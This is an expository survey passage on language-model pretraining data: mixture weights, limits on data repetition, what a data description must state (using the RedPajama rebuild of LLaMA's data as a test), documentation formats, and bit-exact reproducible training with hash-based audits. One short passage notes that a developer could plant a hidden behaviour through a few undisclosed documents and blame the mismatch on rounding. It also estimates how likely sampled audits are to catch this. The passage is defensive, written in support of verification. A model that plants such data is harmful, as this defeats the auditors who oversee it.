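Even with identical data, the best weights change with the length of the run. Kang and colleagues explain this by treating the loss as a sum of separate contributions, $\sum_i \beta_i N_i^{-\gamma_i}$. Here $N_i$ is the number of tokens from source $i$, $\beta_i$ sets the size of its contribution, and $\gamma_i$ sets how quickly its benefit runs out. At the best split, one more token from any source lowers the loss by the same amount, $\lambda$, which gives

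$$N_i = \left(\frac{\beta_i\gamma_i}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(\gamma_i+1)}$$

A longer run has a smaller $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ falls to an eighth, a source with $\gamma = 1$ should supply 2.8 times as many tokens and a source with $\gamma = 0.5$ four times as many. If the two sources started with equal shares, they should then supply tokens in a ratio of 41 to 59. In the experiments, Wikipedia and scientific papers had large weights in short runs, and broader web text became dominant as runs grew longer.

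The measured effect was small over the range tested directly. Weights tuned for 0.3 billion tokens and weights tuned for 1.2 billion each did best at the length they were tuned for, but by less than half a percent in perplexity. Weights from RegMix held up less well at a longer length. Tuned at 0.3 billion tokens, they improved on equal weights by 1.48 points of perplexity at that length but by only 0.25 at four times that length.

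Scarce sources are a bigger problem, because a longer run at the same weight repeats them more times. LLaMA's training run of 1.4 trillion tokens went through Wikipedia 2.45 times at a weight of 4.5%. A 15-trillion-token run, the length Meta used for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, would go through the same text about 26 times at that weight.

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple (2026) measured how many times a model can train on the same data before the repetition becomes harmful. They trained more than 2,000 models of 101 to 805 million parameters on mixtures of abundant general text and one scarce source, such as German text or mathematics. The loss on the scarce source first fell, then rose as the model began to memorize. The number of passes through the source determined when this happened, so the same weight could be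 safe or harmful depending on the size of the source. In a run of 5 billion tokens, for example, a German weight of 10% means half a pass through a collection of 1 billion tokens but ten passes through one of 50 million.

They found that scarce text could be used 15 to 20 times before further repeats did harm, well above the usual advice of about four. That advice came from experiments in which training repeated everything. In a mixture, the general text keeps supplying new material. Their formula for the effective amount of data captures this:

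$$D_{\text{eff}} = (1-h)\,D_{\text{total}} + \tau\,D_{\text{target}}\Bigl[1 + r_1\bigl(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $h$ is the weight of the scarce source, $D_{\text{target}}$ is its size, $r$ is the number of passes, and $\tau$ is the value of its tokens relative to general ones. The fitted number $r_1$ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If $r_1$ were 10, five passes would be worth about 4.3 passes over fresh data, and twenty would be worth about 9.5. The predicted loss falls as $D_{\text{eff}}$ grows, but it also includes a separate penalty that rises with $h$.

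The researchers measured how much training a bad weight wastes by asking how much earlier a run with the best weight would have reached the same loss. Weights from a formula that ignored repetition wasted a median of 88% of the training tokens. Weights from the researchers' own formula, which was built for the purpose, still wasted a median of 26%.

Another of their results shows why the number of passes is better to copy than the weight. With 50 million tokens of German, the best weight was 9.5% for a model of 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one of 539 million. They trained each model for about 100 tokens per parameter, so both weights amount to roughly 20 passes over the German text. Using the smaller model's weight for the larger one would have meant about 100 passes.

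### Why small tests give the wrong weights

The same arithmetic can mislead developers about their own data. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) looked for the best mixture of Wikipedia articles and web text for a model of 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.74 billion tokens. They had 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles and enough web text that none had to be repeated. They searched exhaustively with full-length training runs and found that the best mixture was 15% Wikipedia and 85% web text, or about five passes through the Wikipedia articles.

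They then ran the same search with a sixteenth of the tokens, as a developer on a budget might. This shorter search chose no web text at all, although the best web share was 0.85. A run of 232 million tokens makes only two passes over Wikipedia, so no other text is needed. At full length, training on Wikipedia alone would repeat the articles 32 times.

The remedy is to shrink the scarce source along with the run. If the test uses $1/S$ of the tokens and $1/S$ of the Wikipedia documents, the number of passes stays the same:

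$$\frac{(T/S)\,h}{n/S} = \frac{T\,h}{n}$$

where $T$ is the length of the full run, $h$ the weight and $n$ the size of the source. With this correction, the short test came within 0.10 of the best mixture. Without it, Zhou and colleagues needed two or more test lengths to do as well, at a cost of 19% to 94% of the full run's tokens.

Their evidence is limited because they judged mixtures only by the loss on the scarce kind of text, ran most configurations once, and trained on far fewer tokens than a commercial model. The correction also failed for models of 30 million parameters. These models did best with about 24 passes through Wikipedia, and the cut left them too little text to learn from.

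That failure is relevant to Olmix, which uses proxies of the same size. Chen and colleagues measured their rank correlations on topics from a large web collection, and a run of 100 billion tokens probably repeats little of it, so the correlation may be lower for scarce sources. The cap on repeats in the last step of the search limits this problem, but it also affects the weights. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the cap from two passes to no limit, with the same data and proxies, the weight of software development rose steadily and that of literature fell.

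Counting passes does not fully solve the problem either, because the best number changes with model size. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, drew 80% of the training tokens from a pool of 100 million and varied the number of passes. On scientific and mathematical text, a model of 520 million parameters did better with eight passes than with sixteen in all twelve paired comparisons, even though eight passes used half as many training tokens. Reusing the best count from a smaller model, with 80 million parameters, raised the loss by 0.85 on a pool of medical papers and by 2.49 on a pool of court decisions. A rise of 0.85 more than halves the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token. Few real mixtures take 80% of their text from such a small pool, so the effect should be smaller in ordinary runs.

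### What another team can use

Rules for setting weights carry over better than the weights themselves because they account for the size of each source. A common rule in multilingual training raises each source's natural share to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is called the temperature, and rescales the shares to add up to 1. With $T = 3.33$, two languages with natural shares of 90% and 10% get about 66% and 34%. The survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues found the same temperature in several multilingual models. Another rule, UniMax, spreads training evenly across sources but limits the number of passes through each.

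Kandpal and colleagues limited Comma's training to six passes over any source, and gave small sources the full six because they assumed these were high in quality. Another team could apply the same limit to its own sources and get different weights. That is better than copying a percentage that was right for one collection and one length of run.

Teams can also run the search themselves. Compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the 75 proxy runs that Chen and colleagues recommend for 24 sources take about 7% as much compute as training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The fraction is far smaller for a larger model. Teams could still use a published table as the starting point for the random mixtures, but the benefit is doubtful because a table fitted to someone else's data could be a good or a poor guess. Starting from a good guess gave a final score of 0.763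 bits per byte, against 0.765 from the natural distribution, while a poor guess gave 0.797.

A sampling weight is therefore specific to the pools of text, how they were filtered, and the length of the training run. If a developer publishes the weights without those details, other teams can copy the numbers but have little reason to trust them.

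## What a data description must contain to be followed

A data description can be followed if another team, working only from what the developer published, would build nearly the same corpus. RedPajama-V1, an attempt to rebuild LLaMA's training data, is a good test. Touvron and colleagues had named seven sources with their weights and written about a paragraph on each. Together AI, the cloud company that led the project, chose LLaMA partly because the composition of its dataset was "known". In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) later listed the gaps in the description that they had to fill by guessing.

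Their guesses and other teams' accounts of their own corpora suggest nine things that a description has to state.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Sources | The name and version of each source, with the identifier of every crawl snapshot and the date of every dump |
| Text extraction | The program, its version and the type of file it read |
| Filters | Every rule with its threshold, in order, and preferably the code |
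| Classifiers | The trained classifier, or all its training examples, and the cut-off score |
| Deduplication | The method and its settings, how much text it compared at once, which copy it kept, and where it came in the order of steps |
| Tokenizer | The exact vocabulary and the software that applied it |
| Sampling weights | The numbers, their unit, and any changes during the run |
| Document packing | The sequence length and the markers between documents |
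| Random seed | The value for every step that samples or shuffles |

### Sources and extraction

LLaMA's web text came from five Common Crawl snapshots dated between 2017 and 2020, but Touvron and colleagues did not say which five. Common Crawl released about one a month in those years, so there are more than a million possible sets of five.

Weber and colleagues used the snapshots 2019-30, 2020-05, 2021-04, 2022-05 and 2023-06, where the second number is the week of the year. Three of these are later than 2020, so at most two can match the snapshots used for LLaMA. They say they took the first snapshot of each year, but 2019-30 dates from July, so someone who followed their rule instead of their list would use a different crawl for 2019.

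A data description can sometimes give a range of snapshots instead of a full list. For *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) started from 89 snapshots between CC-MAIN-2013-20 and CC-MAIN-2022-49, and added 12 more up to CC-MAIN-2024-38. These endpoints and counts identify the snapshots as long as the developers skipped none in between.

The same problem affects any source that keeps changing. Touvron and colleagues dated their Wikipedia dumps to June through August 2022, but Weber and colleagues used the dump of March 20, 2023, the latest available when they built the corpus, so the mismatch was more a choice than a gap in the description. Touvron and colleagues gave no date for arXiv and Stack Exchange, which also keep growing. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a corpus of Somali text, gives the date of its Wikipedia dump and the number of documents in each source,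 so another team can check that it has downloaded the same data.

A description also has to name the program used to extract text from web pages. For *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish model, the developers chose to extract text from Common Crawl's raw pages with trafilatura rather than use Common Crawl's ready-made text, which contains leftover menus. Weber and colleagues used the ready-made text for RedPajama-V2, their later and much larger web collection. A description that lists only "Common Crawl" fits both, although tests by Li and colleagues showed that the choice of extraction affects the model.

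### Filters and classifiers

Touvron and colleagues first filtered their web text with CCNet, a public program that scores pages with a small language model. They then trained a classifier to tell pages that Wikipedia cites from random pages, and dropped every page that did not resemble a cited one. They did not publish the classifier, its training examples or the cut-off score.

To rebuild these steps, Weber and colleagues made a series of choices:

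1. CCNet sorts pages into three groups by how closely they resemble Wikipedia's language. They kept the top two groups.
2. They collected 38 million links from a recent English Wikipedia dump and downloaded 300,000 of the pages.
3. They trained a simple classifier on the individual words in those pages.
4. They dropped every page that scored below 0.25, because this left about as much text as LLaMA had.

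Weber and colleagues adjusted the classifier's threshold until their web corpus was about the same size as LLaMA's, so the similar sizes are not evidence that the same pages passed both filters. The threshold is also useless without the classifier, since another classifier would give the same page a different score. Even the list of links would not be enough to rebuild the classifier, because web pages change and disappear.

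Touvron and colleagues were just as vague about their code filters, saying that they used line length and the proportion of letters and digits but giving no numbers. Weber and colleagues used rules similar to those of The Stack, a public code collection. They removed files with a line longer than 1,000 characters, an average line longer than 100 characters, or less than 25% letters and digits. They also required at least 1.5 letters per token and accepted only certain file extensions. The letters-per-token rule depends on the tokenizer, so even this fairly complete list must also name the tokenizer.

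A phrase like "filtered for quality" doesn't specify which filter was used, and a later experiment by the same team shows that the choice can make a large difference. They applied different published filters to one snapshot and trained a model of 468 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of each filtered dataset. Average benchmark scores were similar, from 36.2 to 37.6, but perplexity on the Pile ranged from 19.5 to 36.3, so some of the models predicted varied text much worse than others.

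Weber and colleagues released RedPajama-V2, a collection of 113 billion documents with almost no filtering, and attached 46 quality measures to each document in a large part of it. Another team can then describe a filter as a few thresholds on these public measures, and anyone can apply it to the same text. The collection takes up 270 terabytes, so this is expensive, but it removes most of the guesswork in reproducing a filter.

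### Deduplication

Touvron and colleagues removed books that overlapped by more than 90% but did not say how they measured overlap. Weber and colleagues chose SimHash, one of several fingerprinting methods. Most developers use MinHash for web text, and a description needs to give the MinHash settings as well as name the method.

MinHash treats a document as a set of overlapping runs of words. The similarity $s$ of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together. The fingerprint is a list of numbers, each of which agrees between the two documents with probability $s$. The program cuts the list into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers and treats two documents as possible duplicates if at least one whole band agrees. The chance of this is

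$$P(s) = 1 - \left(1 - s^{r}\right)^{b}$$

The table applies the formula to the published settings of four corpora. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) is a collection of Polish texts from before 1918.

| Corpus | Words per run | Bands | Numbers per band | Chance of catching a pair with similarity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-V2 (filter experiments) | 13 | 9 | 13 | 40% |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 5 | 8 | 8 | 77% |
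| MoganBert-TR | 5 | 14 | 8 | 92% |
| Gaperon (French web text) | 13 | 16 | 8 | 95% |

The actual differences are harder to predict, because the length of the word sequences being compared changes the similarity itself. Altering one word in the middle of a text changes thirteen of its thirteen-word sequences but only five of its five-word sequences.

The description of deduplication for Wieszcz-XIX is close to ideal. The developers state the length of the text runs, the bands, the similarity threshold of 0.8 and the random seed. They also say that deduplication came before tokenization, covered all 298,102 documents and kept the longest copy. It removed only 418 documents, a number that another team with the same files could check.

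The amount of text compared at once can affect deduplication more than the settings do. *Gaperon* describes starting with 3.5 trillion tokens of French web text and removing near-copies within each of ten separate parts, which left 2 trillion tokens. Comparing all the remaining text then reduced it to 822 billion. Either result could be described as "deduplicated with MinHash", although the first is more than twice the size of the second.

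Developers also need to say which copy of a duplicated document they keep, because the choice changes the size of the sources that contain it. The pipeline behind the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) deletes the copy from the lower-ranked source and breaks ties using document quality and fixed rules. Weber and colleagues deduplicated RedPajama-V2 from the newest snapshot to the oldest, so older snapshots lost more documents.

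Some programs also delete text by mistake. *FLUX* (2026), a method for filtering web text, uses a Bloom filter, which is a compact record of passages already processed. The filter saves memory but sometimes mistakes a new passage for one it has already processed. *FLUX* tested six error rates, from one in ten trillion to one in ten, and found that the filter began to remove unique text when the rate was too high. At the chosen setting, two snapshots with 602 billion tokens shrank to 398 billion. Without the error rate, another team could not tell how much of the deleted text was really duplicated.

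### Token counts and the tokenizer

The unique-token counts worked out earlier for LLaMA allow a comparison of the two corpora. Together AI says the team tuned its filters to roughly match these counts.

| Source | RedPajama-V1 | LLaMA (implied) | RedPajama ÷ LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 878 billion | 853 billion | 1.03 |
| C4 | 175 billion | 198 billion | 0.88 |
| GitHub code | 59 billion | 98 billion | 0.60 |
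| Books | 26 billion | 28 billion | 0.93 |
| arXiv | 28 billion | 33 billion | 0.85 |
| Wikipedia | 24 billion | 26 billion | 0.92 |
| Stack Exchange | 20 billion | 27 billion | 0.74 |
| Total | 1,210 billion | 1,263 billion | 0.96 |

The totals are within 4% of each other, but code is 40% short and Stack Exchange is 26% short. The books figure dates from the first release, which included a collection called Books3 that the team later took down over copyright.

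The C4 row is the most informative because C4 is a finished public dataset, so both teams should have had the same text. RedPajama's token count is still 12% lower, probably because the two teams used different tokenizers. *RedPajama-Data*, the project's code, has an example that uses the tokenizer from GPT-NeoX, an earlier open model. LLaMA has its own tokenizer, which splits every number into single digits.

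If the tokenizer explains the whole difference, the Common Crawl row is misleading. LLaMA's 853 billion tokens of web text would be about 754 billion with RedPajama's tokenizer. Weber and colleagues kept 878 billion, which would be about 16% more web text than LLaMA had. The excess would come from matching token counts produced by two different tokenizers. RedPajama would still have about a third less code than LLaMA. These estimates are rough because tokenizers differ more on some kinds of text than on others.

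### Models trained on the rebuilt corpus

Weber and colleagues also trained models on RedPajama-V1 and called them RedPajama-INCITE. They tested them with HELM, a collection of 16 tests from Stanford.

The model with 3 billion parameters scored well for its size, at 0.406 against 0.377 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.357 for GPT-Neo, two open models trained on the Pile. But it trained on 800 billion tokens, while the other two trained on 300 billion and 420 billion, so its higher score may come from longer training.

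The 7-billion-parameter base model is the fairer comparison, because both it and LLaMA-7B trained on about a trillion tokens. It scored 0.431 against LLaMA's 0.472, a gap of 4.1 points. Weber and colleagues say it fell behind only on tests that compare the probabilities of given answers, and did about as well as LLaMA when it had to write the answer itself. In their table, it was 9.8 points behind on average in the four probability-based tests, but also 2.2 points behind in the other twelve. Two tests of ranking search results account for 42% of the gap.

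They suggest two possible causes, the hardware and the data. They trained on Summit, a US government supercomputer whose older processors did not support bf16, the 16-bit number format most developers use. They had to use fp16, which covers a much narrower range of values and can make training unstable. To keep it stable, they lowered the maximum learning rate to 0.00012, less than half of the 0.0003 that Touvron and colleagues used. The data may also be a cause, given the guesses described above.

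The experiment cannot separate the effects of the data and the training setup because both changed together. According to Together AI's *RedPajama 7B now available, instruct model outperforms all open 7B models* (2023), the model also used Pythia's architecture and decayed the learning rate linearly, whereas LLaMA's followed a cosine curve. Separating the causes would take at least one more run, either with LLaMA's settings on the rebuilt data or with Summit's settings on the original data, which only Meta could do.

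OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* comes close to the first. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on RedPajama-V1 with LLaMA's architecture, learning rate schedule and number of steps, but on different hardware. Across 21 scores from another set of tests, their model averaged 0.55 and LLaMA-7B averaged 0.53. The gap between the models is suspiciously large on two of the scores, and without those two, both average about 0.54.

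RedPajama-INCITE and LLaMA-7B appear to have the same average, 0.688, on a similar set of eight tests. However, one of LLaMA's scores, 0.525, seems to come from a different scoring rule. OpenLM Research lists 0.68 under the rule that the other models' scores appear to follow, which puts RedPajama-INCITE about two points behind.

This suggests that the training setup was the larger cause, since the same data produced a model as good as LLaMA when the settings were right. The evidence is not strong, though, because each team trained only one model at this size and OpenLM Research trained its own tokenizer. OpenLM Research also left out two tests on which its model did "suspiciously well", because the training data might have contained the questions. If the data contained questions from the remaining tests too, the scores could hide weaker data.

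A model can match LLaMA on benchmarks even if it was trained on different pages, so matching scores do not show that LLaMA's description was good enough to rebuild its corpus.

### Weights, packing and seeds

LLaMA's data description was strongest on the sampling weights, but RedPajama's was unclear about them. Weber and colleagues describe the hardware and learning rate for their runs but do not say whether they applied LLaMA's weights. Wikipedia makes up 2.0% of RedPajama-V1's tokens and had a weight of 4.5% in LLaMA, so applying LLaMA's weights could have more than doubled its share of the training data.

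In *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe Aether-7B, a model trained mainly on English and Korean text, code and mathematics. They say that anyone can rebuild its corpus "byte-for-byte" from the paper alone. For most components they give the online repository, configuration, token count, weight and licence. They also name the tokenizer, the end-of-document token and the file format.

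This is much more than Touvron and colleagues gave, but the paper alone is still not enough:

- The repositories have no version numbers, although their owners can update them.
- The largest new component is 15 billion tokens of English web pages from a sample of 100 billion. The paper does not say which 15 billion.
- The order of training depends on a random seed, whose value the paper does not print.
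- One component, the "earlier blend", is 90 billion tokens drawn from the other seven in proportions that the paper does not give.

The blend is the most serious gap because it supplies 47% of the mixture, even though it has the lowest weight, 1.0 out of a total of 18.5. The chance of drawing from a component is proportional to its weight times its number of tokens, and the blend has 90 billion tokens. One set of mathematical web pages, with a weight of 3.5, supplies 11% directly, plus an unknown part of the blend's 47%. Kim and colleagues explain the rule in a note under their table, but a reader who skipped the note could take the weights as shares and conclude that the blend supplies only about 5%.

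The release also includes the tokenization script and the training code, which may contain the missing values, so the byte-for-byte claim could hold for the release as a whole as long as the repositories do not change.

A data description needs to explain how documents were packed together, because a model also learns from the boundaries between them. Kim and colleagues insert a marker at each boundary. Without it, the model would have to predict the opening of one document from the unrelated end of another. OpenLM Research put a marker at the beginning of text in training and advises users to add the same marker when they test the model with examples. Users who don't know about the marker may get worse results from the same model.

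A seed matters most when training uses only part of a source. LLaMA's larger models were trained on 64% of the available code, and the order of the shuffled files determined which 64%. SomaliWeb fixes every seed at 0 and keeps all its settings in one configuration file, which is easy to do for a small corpus. Whether two runs on identical data produce identical models is a separate question.

### Datasheets, dataset cards and Croissant

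Researchers have designed several standard formats for documenting datasets, which could make such gaps easier to spot.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, modelled on the documents that come with electronic components. In a datasheet, a dataset's developers answer a fixed list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. The answers are in prose, so developers can address every question and still leave out a filtering threshold.

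Dataset cards are the pages that accompany datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data. They combine free text with a short machine-readable header, which has fields such as language and licence. Models have similar cards. The header of OpenLLaMA's card lists the licence and the RedPajama dataset, but nothing else about the data.

Croissant, a metadata format maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closest to a description that a program can check. *Croissant* (2024) introduced the format as an extension of schema.org, the vocabulary that websites use to describe their content to search engines. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata and that Common Crawl has adopted the latest version.

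MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a name, a description, a licence, a creator, a publication date and a list of files. It recommends a version number, and for each file a checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes). Checksums would show which Wikipedia dump a team used. For datasets that keep growing, the specification advises against checksums on files that will still change, so users have to select data by date.

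The new version can also record provenance by linking a file to its source data and the processing step that produced it. This covers several items on the checklist, but the links can be as vague as a prose description. An example in the specification labels a file "Web Crawl 2023-10" and credits the Common Crawl Foundation. The date next to it shows that "10" means October, but Common Crawl numbers its snapshots by week.

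| Format | Form | Sources and versions | Processing | Sampling weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Written answers to set questions | In prose | In prose | No dedicated question |
| Dataset card | Free text with a short machine-readable header | Mostly in prose | In prose | No field |
| Croissant 1.1 | Machine-readable file | Version numbers, checksums and links to parent datasets | Links to processing steps, with free-text labels | No term |

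None of the three has a dedicated place for sampling weights. An optional extension to Croissant records "sampling decisions", according to the Open Data Institute, but these concern how a dataset was built. A sampling weight belongs to a training run, so the same dataset can have a different weight in each run. A developer could store a weight in Croissant as a field with a constant value, as the specification does with the scale of a film rating. But other people's software would not recognise the field as a weight or be able to determine whether it is based on documents or tokens.

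## Exact and approximate reproduction of a training run

Even a team with a complete data description can end up with a model that differs from the original. Reproducing a training run can mean any of four things:

- getting the same corpus, with the same documents left after filtering and deduplication
- getting the same token stream, with the same tokens in the same order
- getting the same model weights (the trained parameters, not the sampling weights) bit for bit, which is exact reproduction
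- getting a model that performs about as well, which is functional reproduction

A team can achieve each of these without achieving the next.

Two teams can train on the same corpus in different ways. They may use different tokenizers, as the developers of LLaMA and RedPajama probably did with C4. The order of the documents also matters. OPEN-1B, which Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn released in September 2026, was trained on 400 billion tokens from a corpus of 450.5 billion. The random seed determined which 11% of the corpus was left out, so a team using the same corpus with another seed would train on somewhat different text.

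Training on the same token stream can also produce different model weights. Donaghy and colleagues trained a copy of OPEN-1B on the same stream, using PyTorch instead of their own training software. By the end, the two models' losses differed by about 0.2. This gap is probably much larger than it would be between two ordinary runs, because OPEN-1B did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit integers and the copy used 16-bit floating-point numbers.

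The same model weights can get very different test scores under different test settings. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model from a German research consortium. It first scored 9.8% on Minerva-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, because the test settings cut off long solutions before the model reached an answer. With corrected settings, it scored 79.4%.

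Similar performance requires none of the other three. OpenLM Research roughly matched LLaMA's average test scores with different web pages, a different tokenizer and different hardware.

### Why the same recipe gives different model weights

A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of nearly every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and let $\oplus$ stand for addition followed by rounding:

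$$(100 \oplus 0.4) \oplus 0.4 = 100 \qquad\qquad 100 \oplus (0.4 \oplus 0.4) = 101$$

On the left, each 0.4 is lost to rounding when it is added to 100. On the right, the two 0.4s are added first to make 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem. Training a language model involves a huge number of long sums. An ordinary processor may add the numbers one after another, while a GPU splits them across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial sums in a pattern that depends on the chip.

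Donaghy and colleagues describe several other ways in which hardware causes differences:

- Some chips multiply and add in one instruction and round once, while others round after each operation. With three digits, 1.23 × 4.56 + 0.006 gives 5.61 with one rounding and 5.62 with two.
- Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but ordinary processors and Nvidia's GPUs keep them by default.
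- The same seed produces different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU, because each has its own generator.

The number of GPUs also matters. Each GPU computes part of an update to the model, and the order in which the software adds these parts depends on the number of GPUs. In one case, adding them on a single device instead changed the result by about one part in a hundred billion. Changing the number of GPUs also changes the order of the data, since each GPU usually has its own share of the files and its own random number generator. A run on 64 GPUs therefore groups documents into different batches from a run on 48.

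These differences start small, but each training step begins with the parameters from the previous step, so a change in the last digit affects every later step. PyTorch and similar programs offer a deterministic mode that makes a computation repeatable on the same machine, but it does not ensure the same result on different kinds of hardware.

Most people who use a model don't care about tiny differences in its weights, but auditors do. If an honest repeat of a run always gives slightly different weights, a mismatch is not evidence that the developer did anything wrong. A developer could then add a few undisclosed documents, enough to plant a hidden behaviour, and attribute the difference to rounding.

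In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had already got identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU for a language model with 117 million parameters. OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion parameters, and its developers also wanted matching results on ordinary processors and Apple's chips.

### How OPEN-1B's training works

Donaghy and colleagues combined four public datasets. They weighted each by its size, so the mixture is the natural distribution and the model trained on each source for 0.89 epochs.

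| Source | Tokens | Share of tokens | Average tokens per document | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline (web pages) | 300.5 billion | 66.7% | 1,252 | 72.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 59.8 billion | 13.3% | 1,005 | 17.9% |
| The Stack v2 (code) | 54.2 billion | 12.0% | 1,978 | 8.2% |
| Proof-Pile-2 (science and mathematics) | 36.0 billion | 8.0% | 6,743 | 1.6% |

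To correct for document length, the program divides each source's token share by its average document length, which gives the relative chance of drawing a document from that source. Proof-Pile-2 has the longest documents, so it supplies 8% of the tokens with only 1.6% of the draws.

Three random number generators, all based on a single published seed (42), determine the order of the data:

1. One generator picks the source of the next document.
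2. Another shuffles each source's files. Its seed combines the main seed with the source's name and the epoch number.
3. The last one shuffles the documents within each file.

The program then joins the documents and cuts them into numbered windows before dividing the windows among the GPUs. With $R$ GPUs, window $m$ goes to GPU $m \bmod R$. Window 60 goes to GPU 12 in a run on 48 GPUs and to GPU 4 in a run on 8, but its contents are the same. A single computer can therefore rebuild exactly what the whole cluster processed.

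Gensyn's software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every chip and never combines a multiplication and an addition into one operation. It treats extremely small numbers as zero on all chips because Apple's GPUs do so. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The developers also fixed the order in which GPUs and machines combine their results.

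They published the full dataset, a checkpoint for every 100 steps of the 80,957-step training run, and a hash for every step. Each hash works like a checksum of that step's data, parameters, gradients and optimizer state.

An auditor can then replay a step on one machine:

1. The auditor loads the state of the model before the step.
2. The audit program rebuilds the step's data from the seed and the dataset. Most steps used about 4.7 million tokens.
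3. It repeats the work of all 48 GPUs one at a time and adds the results in the same order as the cluster did.
4. It updates the parameters and compares the new hash with the published one.

Checkpoints come only every 100 steps, so reproducing a step between two of them presumably requires replaying every step since the earlier one. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, one H100, the data-center GPU they used, would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and almost two and a half years for the whole run. They therefore propose that many volunteers each check a few steps.

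How much such an audit is worth depends on how many steps the volunteers cover. If a developer tampered with $t$ of the $N$ steps and auditors replayed $k$ steps at random, the chance of catching at least one is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^{t}$$

Replaying 1,000 steps would have a 71% chance of catching tampering in 100 steps but just a 1.2% chance of catching it in a single step, so only a complete audit can rule out a small change. A typical step of OPEN-1B contains 1,152 sequences, which is enough room for a few harmful documents.

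### What the audit costs and what it proves

Exact reproducibility made training much slower. On the same 48 GPUs, PyTorch processed 1.14 million tokens per second, while the reproducible software processed 217,500, which is 5.2 times slower. Hashing added about six seconds per step, reducing the speed to 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. Training took 27.8 days and would have taken about four with PyTorch.

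The 8-bit arithmetic reduced the slowdown. On one machine with eight GPUs, the reproducible software took 12.2 times as long as PyTorch with 16-bit numbers and 6.8 times as long with 8-bit numbers. The developers also trained OPEN-1B on far less text than they might have. It averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier Ai2 model trained on ten times as many tokens.

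If auditors replayed every step and every hash matched, they would have proved that the declared data, in the declared order, produced the released model weights, and that nobody added undisclosed text during training. A full audit would still not prove that the data is lawful or good, since a harmful document in the declared data would pass. The audit also starts with the finished corpus, so it can't check how other teams collected and filtered the four datasets. Donaghy and colleagues did not remove duplicates between the two web datasets, so the model may have seen some pages more than once.

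People can't tell what a model learned just by knowing its exact training text, so the claim that an audit lets them know for certain which biases may be present is too strong.

Outside auditors who replay a step also have to trust Gensyn's own software to do the arithmetic, because RepOps is proprietary, according to Donaghy and colleagues. Gensyn also has a commercial interest in the method. *Verde*, the company's post about its verification system, describes a marketplace where developers rent computing power from strangers, which requires a way to check the strangers' work.

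### Fully open model families

Other fully open models do not offer this kind of audit. Apart from model weights and training code, these are the main things that each family's developers publish:

| Model family | Developer | Also published |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group | Many intermediate checkpoints and a fixed data order |
| Marin | Marin community | Training data and recipe |
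| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | Training data or the recipe for rebuilding it |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | Training data, intermediate checkpoints, and the size and use of each source |
| Prelude 9B | OpenEuroLLM | Training data, intermediate checkpoints and logs |
| Soofi S | German research consortium | Token counts and repeats for each source, scripts and logs, with one source only in summary |
| OPEN-1B | Gensyn | Training data, checkpoints every 100 steps, hashes and an audit program |

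Comma, the model trained on openly licensed text, also belongs in this group. Pythia is now mainly of historical interest as a model, but it is still useful for research because its fixed data order lets a researcher work out which documents the model had seen by an intermediate checkpoint.

In the best recent comparison, Droste and colleagues ran 16 base models through the same tests with the same prompts. The English and German columns below are averages over their tests. LBPP is a programming test designed to limit the effect of leaked questions. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so the table also gives the number used per token.

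| Model | Release | Parameters in use | English | German | LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | Fully open except one source | 3 billion of 32 billion | 77.3 | 85.3 | 31.0 |
| Olmo 3 | Fully open | 32 billion | 75.8 | 74.7 | 32.1 |
| Apertus | Fully open | 70 billion | 71.1 | 79.4 | 6.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Weights and much of the data | 3 billion of 32 billion | 76.7 | 80.7 | 38.1 |
| Ministral 3 | Open weights | 14 billion | 77.8 | 84.3 | 27.0 |
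| Gemma 3 | Open weights | 27 billion | 79.0 | 85.1 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | Open weights | 3 billion of 35 billion | 81.3 | 87.6 | 32.4 |

In English, Qwen3.5 is 4.0 points ahead of Soofi S and 5.5 ahead of Olmo 3. On LBPP, Olmo 3 is only 0.3 points behind Qwen3.5. Fully open models are therefore fairly close to open-weight models of similar size. The comparison dates from July 2026 and leaves out the largest open-weight families, such as Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, so the gap between the best models of each kind is probably wider. It also leaves out Marin and Prelude 9B. The developers of Soofi S chose the tests, and half of the headline result is about German, the language they gave extra weight to in training.

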